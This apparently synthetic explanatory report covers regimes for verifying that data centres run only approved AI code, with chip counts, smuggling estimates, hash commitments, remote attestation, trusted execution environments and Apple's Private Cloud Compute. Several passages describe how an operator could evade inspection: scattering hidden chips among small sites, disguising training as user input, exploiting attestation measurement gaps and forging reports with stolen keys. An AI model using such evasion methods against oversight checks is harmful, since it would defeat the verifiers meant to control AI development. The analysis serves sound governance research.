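# Verifying that only approved code runs on the world's AI computers, and what it would cost in trade secrets

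## What would a verified-code regime check, and whose secrets are at stake?

Large AI models run on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic these models need. Companies keep these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, where they do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, which fill a terabyte or more for the largest models. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers. A visitor walking past the racks cannot tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, or which model it is.

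A verified-code regime would require the operator, the party that owns and runs the computers (technical papers say "prover"), to satisfy a verifier, perhaps a regulator or a rival government, that the chips run only programs and models on an agreed list. No such regime exists. As of 2026 there are designs, some early hardware tests, many estimates, and analogies with law and nuclear arms control, so most statements about what a regime could do are about designs.

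*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo Design, a firm that builds verification devices, dates the field of AI verification to a 2020 paper by researchers from industry, universities and think tanks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early detailed design, in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, operators would keep training records good enough to explain those snapshots, and governments would track chips through the supply chain. Two long reports followed in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out six largely independent layers of checking, from features inside the chip to whistleblowers, and warned that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager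 and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rated rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China auditing each other's data centres, and the group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

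### Three claims in one

"Only approved code runs" sounds like a single statement, but a verifier would have to establish three things:

1. The verifier knows where the computers are, all of them or very nearly all.
2. Each of those computers runs programs on the approved list and nothing else.
3. Someone who assumes that the operator is lying can still confirm both of the above.

A verifier has to know where the world's data centres are as well as what happens inside them. A complete map is useless without monitoring, and even flawless monitoring of declared sites would miss an undeclared one. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

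A verifier must confirm that the chips run approved code and nothing else. If an operator truthfully shows that an approved model is answering users on 90% of its chips, the verifier still needs an account of the other 10%. Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared work follows the rules from checking that no undeclared work exists, whether in a hidden building or in unexplained hours at a known one. Nobody can observe an absence directly, so the usual approach is to account for computing capacity until none is left for undeclared work. Shavit would rule out a forbidden training run partly by establishing which runs took place.

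Verification is hard because the two sides distrust each other. If the verifier believed the company's own logs, it could just read them. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes that neither side trusts any information-processing chip unless it made and assembled that chip at home. The verifier therefore cannot rely on the operator's chips to report on themselves, and the operator has to worry that the verifier's monitoring devices will spy on it.

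A regime could enforce its list of approved code perfectly and still have a dangerous model on the list, so it also needs a way to judge which models belong there. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats certifying model evaluations as a separate goal from tracking chips and checking that they do no large-scale training.

### Why AI chips, and why training

The proposals would leave most of the world's computers, including office servers, laptops and phones, uninspected and free to run unapproved code. This is partly for practical reasons. AI chips greatly outperform other hardware at AI work, and *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, adds that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies hold much of it. Data and algorithms have no comparable physical form to inspect. There is also an ethical reason, since Shavit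 argued that enforcing such rules on every device would mean surveillance of people's personal computers, which he thought highly unacceptable.

This restraint has a drawback, which Shavit acknowledged. People can train small models, or modify large ones, on consumer hardware, and some of those models could do real harm. Old chips without the right security features are also already in circulation. The regime cannot detect any training run small enough to fit on this unmonitored hardware.

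Researchers disagree about how low the threshold needs to be. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspections must cover small data centres too. They also assume rapid progress in algorithms, which would let the same number of chips produce a more capable model. If both assumptions hold, a threshold of thousands of chips would look too high within a few years.

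Within the monitored data centres, the central rule is usually some version of "inference with approved models, no unapproved training". This is because inspectors can test a finished model once and their findings hold for every unchanged copy, while training produces a model that nobody has tested.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, makes this division by using separate data centres. Inference data centres run only approved models. Training and experiments happen in research data centres, which the plan treats as much more dangerous and subjects to closer monitoring. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty, instead aims to rule out prohibited activities such as large-scale training. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips, the operator must switch them off.

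Cankaya wants more than this. His hardest case is an operator who runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. He argues that a system able to catch that would also catch unapproved models and secret training. The system would need evidence that identifies each individual computation, not just coarse totals such as the share of chip time that goes to training. A treaty could aim for less, and a rule about which models run is easier to check than a rule about what people do with them. Even the clearer distinction between training and inference is sometimes hard to draw, since some training methods have the model generate enormous numbers of trial answers, which is inference, before anyone adjusts its weights.

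### Checking companies, and checking rivals

Even without special technology, a government can do a lot to deter and detect cheating by companies on its own soil. It can demand records, punish people who falsify them, search premises, and protect employees who report violations.

Between rival states, most of that disappears. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the operator is a government acting together with all its domestic companies, with some of the best hackers in the world. The police, the auditors and perhaps the chip maker are then on the operator's side, and a whistleblower has to get past a security service, not just a manager. The verifier is a coalition of the same kind, and it hopes to get the operator's weights, code and data from the inspection.

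The secrecy problem also gets worse when the inspector works for a rival government. A company that shows its unpublished methods to a domestic regulator risks a leak, but showing them to a rival government's inspector gives them directly to the party it was hiding them from.

On the other hand, rivals can trade access. Each state would typically both run AI computers and inspect the other's, so neither could demand an inspection that it would refuse to undergo. Shavit pointed to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which Russia let Americans randomly inspect its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A domestic scheme that relies on courts and honest chip makers would not work between rivals, whereas a design that works between rivals should also work domestically. Most of the technical literature therefore starts with rivals, even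 though a domestic regime could probably begin sooner and with cruder tools.

### What there is to steal

A large AI data centre holds four kinds of secret. The sizes below are more certain than the lifespans, which are judgements.

| Secret | Whose | Rough size | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer's | A terabyte or more for the largest models | Until better models overtake it |
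| Algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models) | The developer's | Often short enough to memorise | Until rivals find the same method; useful for later models as well |
| Training data | The developer's and its suppliers' | Many terabytes | Often several generations of models |
| Prompts and answers | Customers', including governments' | Usually kilobytes each, vast in total | From minutes to decades, depending on the content |

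Limiting how fast data can leave a building protects model weights very well but hardly protects training methods at all, because a method can be described in far less data. Suppose a spy has a hidden channel out of the building that carries a thousand bits a second. Sending a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, while sending a ten-page description of a new training method, at 20,000 characters, would take less than three minutes.

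A method may leak without a communication channel, because a person can remember it and leave. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* expects algorithms to escape mainly through people entering and leaving, and a RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights likewise describes a broad attack surface centred on humans. But some algorithmic progress consists of better datasets, which are too large for an inspector to memorise.

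Leaks would also harm the regime, as well as the company. Whoever steals a set of weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on chips that no inspector watches. Stolen methods let a secret project do more with the few chips it has. So an inspection that reveals many secrets to gain certainty about known data centres may strengthen the projects that inspectors cannot see.

Customers have the least say. A hospital or law firm that sends documents to an AI model is not a party to the agreement, but its text passes through the machines under inspection. Governments are customers too, and Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that a future treaty may have to cover even that work.

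### Committing to a record without showing it

Many of the designs try to soften this conflict with hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a fingerprint 64 characters long. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the fingerprint begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, it begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

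Suppose a data centre handles a million requests on Monday. That evening the operator gives the verifier a hash, or fingerprint, of each record but keeps the records themselves, a method called hash commitment. On Friday the verifier picks request 482,113 at random, and the operator has to produce a record whose hash matches Monday's. It cannot swap in a more innocent-looking record, because the hash would not match. The verifier holds only hashes for the other 999,999 requests.

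Commitments have two weaknesses. If a record is easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, the verifier can hash every possibility and see which one matches, so the operator should add a long random number to the record before hashing it. The more serious weakness is that an operator could commit to a false record, since a commitment only exposes later changes.

It therefore matters where the record comes from. In Shavit's design, the chip's own firmware takes the snapshot of the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) instead proposes putting network taps, devices that record or fingerprint the data passing through a cable, on the data centre's link to the outside world. The taps would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Cankaya's design also uses taps. The verifier would receive only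 signed hashes, and the operator would open a random sample of the full records inside a secure environment that releases only an agreed result.

### When cheating does not pay

None of this has to make cheating impossible. Shavit borrowed from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, an operator who would gladly break the rules but only if it can still appear to comply. Such an operator stays honest when

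*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the penalty that follows and *G* the expected gain from cheating. If the penalty is five times the gain, a detection chance above 20% is enough.

Random sampling can reach that figure with few audits when the forbidden work is large. Suppose the verifier audits one computation in every thousand and always recognises a forbidden one when it audits it. An operator who hides 1,000 forbidden computations then faces a 63% chance of detection, and one who hides 5,000 faces a chance of over 99%. But an operator who needs only 200 faces a chance of about 18%, and would still expect to gain by going ahead if the penalty were five times the gain. Sampling therefore suits large training runs, which involve thousands or millions of successive updates to the weights, much better than it suits rules against a few small, valuable computations.

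Because *p* cannot exceed 1, the inequality also shows that even certain detection fails to deter if the gain is larger than the penalty. A company facing its own regulator can lose its licence, but there may be no penalty large enough to deter a state that expects a decisive military advantage, and such a state may stop caring whether it appears to comply. Speed of detection matters here, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

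Ambiguity also weakens the condition. A hash that fails to match might mean fraud, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. An operator that can plausibly blame a malfunction may escape the penalty, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach, the agreement collapses under false alarms. Cankaya proposes that the two sides test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either malfunction or malice. Each escalation would show the verifier more of the operator's records, so a system that often malfunctions would expose secrets even when nobody cheats.

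## How much of the world's AI computing could be brought under inspection?

Audits and hash commitments work only on computers that the verifier has found. For AI chips, two governments that inspected each other's company records could probably find well over 90% of the world's computing power, because a few companies make the chips and a few others own most of them. Nobody has a comparable plan for ordinary servers. The estimate for AI chips is based on market estimates, smuggling cases and one research group's model of how a government would cheat, because no two governments have ever done such a count.

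### The size of the stock

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks chips, data centres and AI models. Its *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's newer TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's AI computing stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the same date, up from 2.5 million in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would reach about 57 million by the end of 2026.

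Because of this growth, chips sold in the last two years hold most of the computing power, so a verifier who overlooked every chip made before 2022 would miss little of the total.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had the most, followed by Microsoft with nearly 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million. Much of this is for rent, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Inspectors would need to look beyond the best-known AI developers, because the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI.

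Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18% or so is in countries that an agreement between only the United States and China would not bind. Some of those chips belong to American companies, which the US government could order to cooperate, but the host governments would still have to let Chinese inspectors in. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would offer these countries data centres, access to AI models and a share of the resulting wealth in return for following the rules.

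### From the factory to the first buyer

A count of AI chips would start at the factories. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few plants, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. Under Plan A, both governments would order these firms to ship only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. The auditors could compare the number of chips a factory reports with the wafers, memory and packaging it has used.

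Outsiders cannot count the world's AI chips precisely. *AI Chip Sales* relies on company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The public estimates also leave out smaller chip makers. Figures that might be off by half are too imprecise for finding the last 1.5% of the chips, so the verifier would need the manufacturers' own records.

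If the United States is the verifier, this step is weakest at China's own factories, because Huawei and SMIC answer to the government under suspicion. Their output is small for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also reports that China cannot yet make frontier chips at the scale it wants. If Beijing hid half of Huawei's 2026 output, that would equal less than 2% of Nvidia's output that year. But domestic chips are becoming more important within China. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

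Sales records help count chips after they leave the factory, but often only as far as the first buyer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else.

Smugglers divert chips later in the supply chain. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that lacked the capacity to store or use them. Prosecutors say this company sent most of the servers on towards China through brokers. A 2025 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes resellers who work through shell companies abroad and relabel shipments as tea or toys. Nvidia's staff carried out an on-site inspection over one order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company because it was so large, but the order still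 appears on Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases.

Customs data provide another check, since two countries record each shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Such a gap indicates a route and a rough value, but not which building the servers are in. World Trade Atlas also warns that customs codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, so the gap needs some interpretation.

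The American part of this paper trail exists largely because of export controls. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful chips and has refused them by default for China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). But a licence covers a sale, and nobody has to report where the chip is three years later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore calls for requiring sellers to establish who their customers are. IFP, a policy institute, recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track US chip sales and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing. US rules also generally let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres in third countries, so someone who knows such a chip's location and legal owner may still not know who is using it.

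### How many chips have already gone missing?

Epoch AI estimated the amount of computing power smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It reduced this figure for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of resellers in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

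The interval is wide partly because two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on the list of alleged diversions, so a single undiscovered scheme of that size would raise the total considerably. Most of the allegations also remain unproven in court.

Still, the estimate gives a rough idea of how well existing methods work. If 3% of the world's stock went to China illegally and investigators noticed a quarter of it, then a little over 2% of the stock is in China unnoticed by outsiders. The rest would come to nearly 98%, even with today's patchy enforcement. Any figure in the high nineties therefore mostly reflects how few chips anyone has tried to hide, rather than how skilled investigators are at finding them. To reach 98.5%, investigators would have to trace about half of the smuggled chips and find the rooms they are in, which they can't learn from an indictment of the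 seller.

### Counting racks and looking for buildings

Once inspectors had the sales records, they would ask each operator to declare its data centres, then visit them and count the chips. The second of the two large diversion cases shows why they should count in person. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment on site, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, roughly 50,000 fewer than the import records showed. The rest may be in China, but Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

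A count is accurate only for the day of the visit, because an operator could move a rack to another site after inspectors have counted it. Inspectors would have to record serial numbers and either visit several sites at once or leave monitoring equipment behind. Plan A would simplify this by moving nearly all chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit.

Inspectors would need their own map to find undeclared buildings, and outsiders currently don't have a complete one. Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images and building permits, but the sites it has mapped hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds because so little information about them is public.

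A large hidden site would be detectable from its size and electricity use. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 1.5% of the 2025 stock, or 330,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 520 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A single site that size needs heavy power lines and large cooling equipment, both visible from above.

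If the operator splits the same chips among 100 buildings, each needs only about 5 megawatts, and inspectors have to pick them out from many factories and ordinary data centres. Electricity bills would be unreliable evidence, since a government hiding chips can falsify its utilities' records. A foreign verifier would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence and informants.

### What do 98.5% and 0.1% measure?

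Both figures go back to the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects. In the scenario it uses, China competently diverts chips starting one year before an agreement takes effect, while the United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A. The group estimated how much computing power China could have at the start of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power.

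The 0.1% figure is the optimistic end of the model's 80% interval for the hidden share, rather than the expected result. Astral Codex Ten's figure of 98.5% located is close to the pessimistic end, where 1.4% is hidden and 98.6% located, so it is fairly cautious by the model's standards. It still depends on the model's assumptions, and even if those hold, an 80% interval normally leaves about a one-in-ten chance of a worse result. The hidden share could also exceed 1.4% if diversion began three years early or the American government enforced the rules badly. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about this part of the work and that it remains substantially uncertain.

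The group's median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. This is different from the 1.5% figure. In a scenario with about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, it is about 0.75% of the total. In one branch of that scenario, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25%.

As the stock grows, the same percentage stands for many more chips:

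| Date | World stock, in H100-equivalents | 0.1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, estimated | 22 million | 22,000 | 330,000 |
| End of 2026, if the stock grows 2.6-fold | 57 million | 57,000 | 860,000 |
| Start of 2029, in the AI 2040 scenario | 200 million | 200,000 | 3 million |

An operator could reach 330,000 H100-equivalents with fewer physical chips, because newer chips are faster than the H100. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. About 130,000 chips like those would be enough.

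A hidden project with 330,000 H100s would still have more computing power than the world's largest AI data centre had in June 2025, which was about 300,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. Running as one cluster at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, the chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about six weeks. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run. The project would be tiny compared with the rest of the world's computing, but each year it could train several models as capable as the best of 2025, and more capable ones if better methods leaked to it.

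The supplement's interval is a share of the world's chips, so it doesn't support Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. If China holds about 10% of the world's computing power, then 1.5% of the world's total is about 15% of China's, and American inspectors could be missing that much while the worldwide figure stayed at 98.5%.

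China would need its own estimate of possible American cheating. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power, so it could hide the same 330,000 H100-equivalents by diverting about 2% of its chips. But most of those chips belong to a few companies with many employees and public accounts, which would make a large diversion harder to hide.

### The chips that are hardest to reach

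The 98.5% may not include older and weaker chips. In 2025, for AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the same forecasters counted only chips above a cut-off just below the performance of the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021. If they kept this definition, earlier GPUs would be excluded, however many there were. *AI Chip Sales* tracks only dedicated AI chips, so the 22 million also excludes gaming cards. Millions of private individuals buy gaming cards, and no government could register them all without the kind of intrusion into people's homes that Shavit rejected.

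A government with more to hide would probably scatter modern chips among small sites. The grey market already supplies chips on this scale. In 2024, journalists found more than 70 Chinese distributors, many of which sold dozens of chips a month, and one vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A room with 300 H100s draws about half a megawatt, which is far too little to stand out in a satellite image.

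But to scatter 330,000 H100s over rooms of about 300 each, a government would need 1,100 rooms, with technicians, guards and landlords for each, and any of these people might reveal the secret. If training can run efficiently across many sites, a possibility Harack and colleagues plan for, inspectors have to treat the 1,100 rooms as one large data centre. If it can't, the rooms would be much less useful for training, though each could still run finished models. Training across sites also sends a lot of data between them, which inspectors could look for.

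A verifier may know about a military data centre and still have no right to enter it. A machine-written summary in OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) describes a secret $9 billion package for AI chips and infrastructure at American intelligence agencies. At the price of New Carlisle, which cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This one programme would make up about 0.3% of the projected stock at the end of 2026, three times the optimistic 0.1%. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, found that China's military is also acquiring advanced American chips.

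A verifier can inspect at most the share of chips it has located. If both countries sign, the third countries join and the factories share their records, inspectors could probably find about 97% to 99% of the world's AI computing power, judging by the smuggling estimates and the AI Futures Project's model. Any military exemption would reduce that figure. If the third countries stay out, inspectors would have a clear right of entry to only about 82%, even though they would know where many of the other chips are.

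### Ordinary servers

Ordinary servers would be much harder to bring under inspection. Companies have been buying them for decades, often second-hand, and keep them in offices, basements and rented cabinets, and nobody has a register of who owns them. Inspectors who visited only the hyperscale operators, the companies with the largest data centres, would reach about 48% of the world's data-centre capacity, going by Synergy Research Group's figures. That share includes the AI data centres already counted. The rest belongs to smaller providers and to companies that run their own machines.

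A government could try to license new server processors at the factory, as Plan A would do with AI chips. But machines already in use would stay outside the scheme for years, and the verifier would gain little from tracking processors so poorly suited to AI work. The ordinary servers that matter most are those in AI data centres, which load programs onto the AI chips and feed them data. Inspectors would check these along with the rest of the site. A verifier could then hope to establish that nearly all AI chips and the servers attached to them run only approved code, but it could not establish this for the world's other computers.

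## How would code be approved, and could chips prove that they run it?

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need a list of approved programs and a way to check that each chip runs only those. Drawing up the list exposes trade secrets before anyone inspects a data centre, because a reviewer normally has to read a program to know what it does. Many recent chips can help with the check by signing a report of the software they have loaded. A government could probably rely on such reports from its own companies, but not from a hostile state, which physically holds the chips and may control the company that made them.

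### Putting a program on the list

Each entry on the list would be a hash, a string of 64 characters that identifies a program without describing it. A regulator cannot tell from the hash whether the program is a chatbot or software for training one, so somebody has to examine the program first. Under an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, both governments would have to approve every entry, which means their reviewers would study each other's code.

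Nobody can usefully read a model's weights, so reviewers would test the model and then record a hash of its weights. They can read the inference code, which runs the model, but it reveals some algorithmic secrets, such as the model's architecture (the way its calculations fit together) and the techniques that make it run efficiently. Training code reveals much more because it shows how to make the next model. An approved list limited to finished models and their inference code would therefore expose less than one that also covers training and experiments.

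*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) leaves open whether a company could withhold sensitive material from reviewers. Weights and users' messages are data that the program processes, so hiding them should not hurt the review much. But the software for serving a large model is complicated, and a reviewer who sees only part of it may be unable to judge the whole. Nvidia proposes a design in which a developer's model runs on a customer's premises while the developer keeps control of its weights and source code, and both parties check that the model runs in an approved environment. Somebody still has to approve that environment, and a government would want to read the code first.

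Reviewers also have to connect the code they read with the code that runs. Programmers write source code, a compiler turns it into machine code, and the chip's report normally contains a hash of the machine code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so reviewers can compile the source they read and check that its hash matches the one in the report. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual. Many companies let a trusted outside service do the compiling instead, but rival governments would first have to find a service they both trust.

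Developers also change their code often. Gloria Z gives this as one reason not to build a model permanently into a chip, which would stop the chip from running anything else. If a developer finishes a new version of its inference software every week and a review takes four weeks, its chips will always run code at least four weeks old. The delay matters most for security fixes, because the approved version has a known hole until reviewers approve the new one. If reviewers hurry, they may approve code they have not understood. They could save time by reading only the changes since the last version, or by requiring a small core that rarely changes and limits what the rest of the software can do.

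### No test can sort every program

Software could help with the reviews but not take them over completely. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever output a newly trained model. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program A finishes. A programmer could write a program B that runs A, discards A's output and, if A finishes, trains a small model and outputs it. B would output a newly trained model if and only if A finishes, so checking B would show whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

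Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right, including about code an opponent has written to confuse it, but a reviewer can still understand a particular program. A regime could avoid the theorem's limit by accepting only programs in a restricted language. StableHLO, for example, is a format that describes a machine-learning computation as a graph of standard operations on arrays of numbers. If the rules also banned open-ended loops and limited the size of the graph, every program would finish, and a checker could trace each number from input to output and look for any route from the results back into the weights. An operator might still disguise training, for instance by feeding in weights as though they were a user's document, so the rules would have to limit inputs too. Developers would also have to rewrite their software to meet these rules.

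Alternatively, the regime could leave the programming language unrestricted, refuse any program that the checker cannot clear, and accept some false alarms. If a developer submitted 500 changes a month and the checker wrongly stopped 2% of them, human reviewers would have to read ten harmless pieces of code each month. Each false alarm would expose code to the reviewers that could otherwise have stayed private.

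Neither approach works if an approved program can run other programs. The software that runs Python, a common programming language, has the same hash whether it is printing a greeting or training a model. Once running, approved software would have to refuse any new code.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Remote attestation would let a verifier compare a distant chip with the list. The details differ between manufacturers, but the basic steps are similar:

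1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, code in its permanent memory hashes the next piece of software before handing over to it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on.
3. A protected register combines these hashes. If its current value is *R* and the hash of the next piece is *m*, the new value is *H*(*R*, *m*), where *H* is a hash function. A change to any piece, or to their order, changes the final value.
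4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number, the final value and the versions of its built-in software. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, rejects versions with known flaws, and looks for the final value on the approved list.

A related feature, secure boot, makes a machine refuse to start software that lacks an approved signature. The chip needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, and no secret, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025). Attestation is more vulnerable to key theft, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can forge its reports.

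The report also covers only what the designers chose to measure. Suppose a program normally answers users but adjusts the model's weights if someone starts it with a different setting. If the measurement includes the program file but not the setting, both uses produce the same report. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps like this in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, and Gloria Z thinks they may be the most likely way for such a system to fail. Similarly, if the software hashes the weights before converting them into the form the chip will use, an operator may be able to run a different model under the approved hash.

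### Shutting the operator out of its own machine

Attestation would be of little use if the operator could alter a program after the chip had signed its report. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The hardware isolates part of the computer, usually by encrypting its memory, so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change what is inside. Without this protection, Cohere's *Security Model* points out, whoever supplies the computers can read anything in their memory. Cloud companies now offer TEEs that hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers no longer have to write special software for them.

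Large models also need AI chips. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100, extends the TEE to the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and hardware firewalls block the operator's access to it. The main processor encrypts the weights and the users' data before sending them to the GPU, and they enter the protected region only after the GPU's security components have checked the environment. The GPU signs its own report with its own key, and the verifier can receive this report together with the main processor's.

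AI companies have commercial reasons to want servers that can prove what software they have loaded. Anthropic has described using such servers to protect its models' weights and to show that users' data stays private. A developer can withhold the key that decrypts its weights until a server proves that it has loaded the right software. This helps protect the weights from a dishonest cloud company, but an operator that trained the model already has the weights and does not need the key.

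The greater difficulty is that a good report covers only one TEE. An operator could run an approved model in one virtual machine and something else in a second on the same hardware. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of that capacity went unreported, it could perform 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 116 days. The verifier would therefore need repeated reports from every chip and an account of all its computing time, perhaps with the help of external devices.

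### Apple's published software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best working example of software that outsiders can check. Apple introduced it in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for the model on a phone. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on open software for the same purpose, calls Apple's system the state of the art.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they have no remote login that staff could use to add more. Apple enters the measurements of each release in a public log and cannot later remove them without detection. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the servers' signed reports, then encrypts the request so that only servers whose software is in the log can read it. Apple also promises to publish every release within 90 days of logging it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers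 can start a release on a Mac, modify it and try it with demonstration models. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

A treaty would need code to be reviewed before it runs, but outsiders may have only the hash of an Apple release for up to 90 days while it is already handling requests. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple has also released source code for only some components, and that researchers cannot reproduce its builds. When they tested the system from the outside, it did not always behave as Apple's documents and source code had led them to expect. In the published code, for instance, a server checks the signature on a user's access token, but the real servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out, so the check seemed to be switched off. Strangers would still have needed a second valid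 token to get in, but the result shows that reviewers would have to test the running system as well as read its published source code.

Other companies publish less. *OpenPcc* reports that Google's comparable system is closed source, with no machine code for outsiders to inspect, and that Anthropic has published only a high-level overview of its approach. Google says an outside auditor has validated its design and that it plans further attestation. Apple keeps its production models private but publishes the software around them, so a company can evidently let outsiders inspect that software without revealing its weights. Developers whose advantage lies in their inference code may be less willing to do the same.

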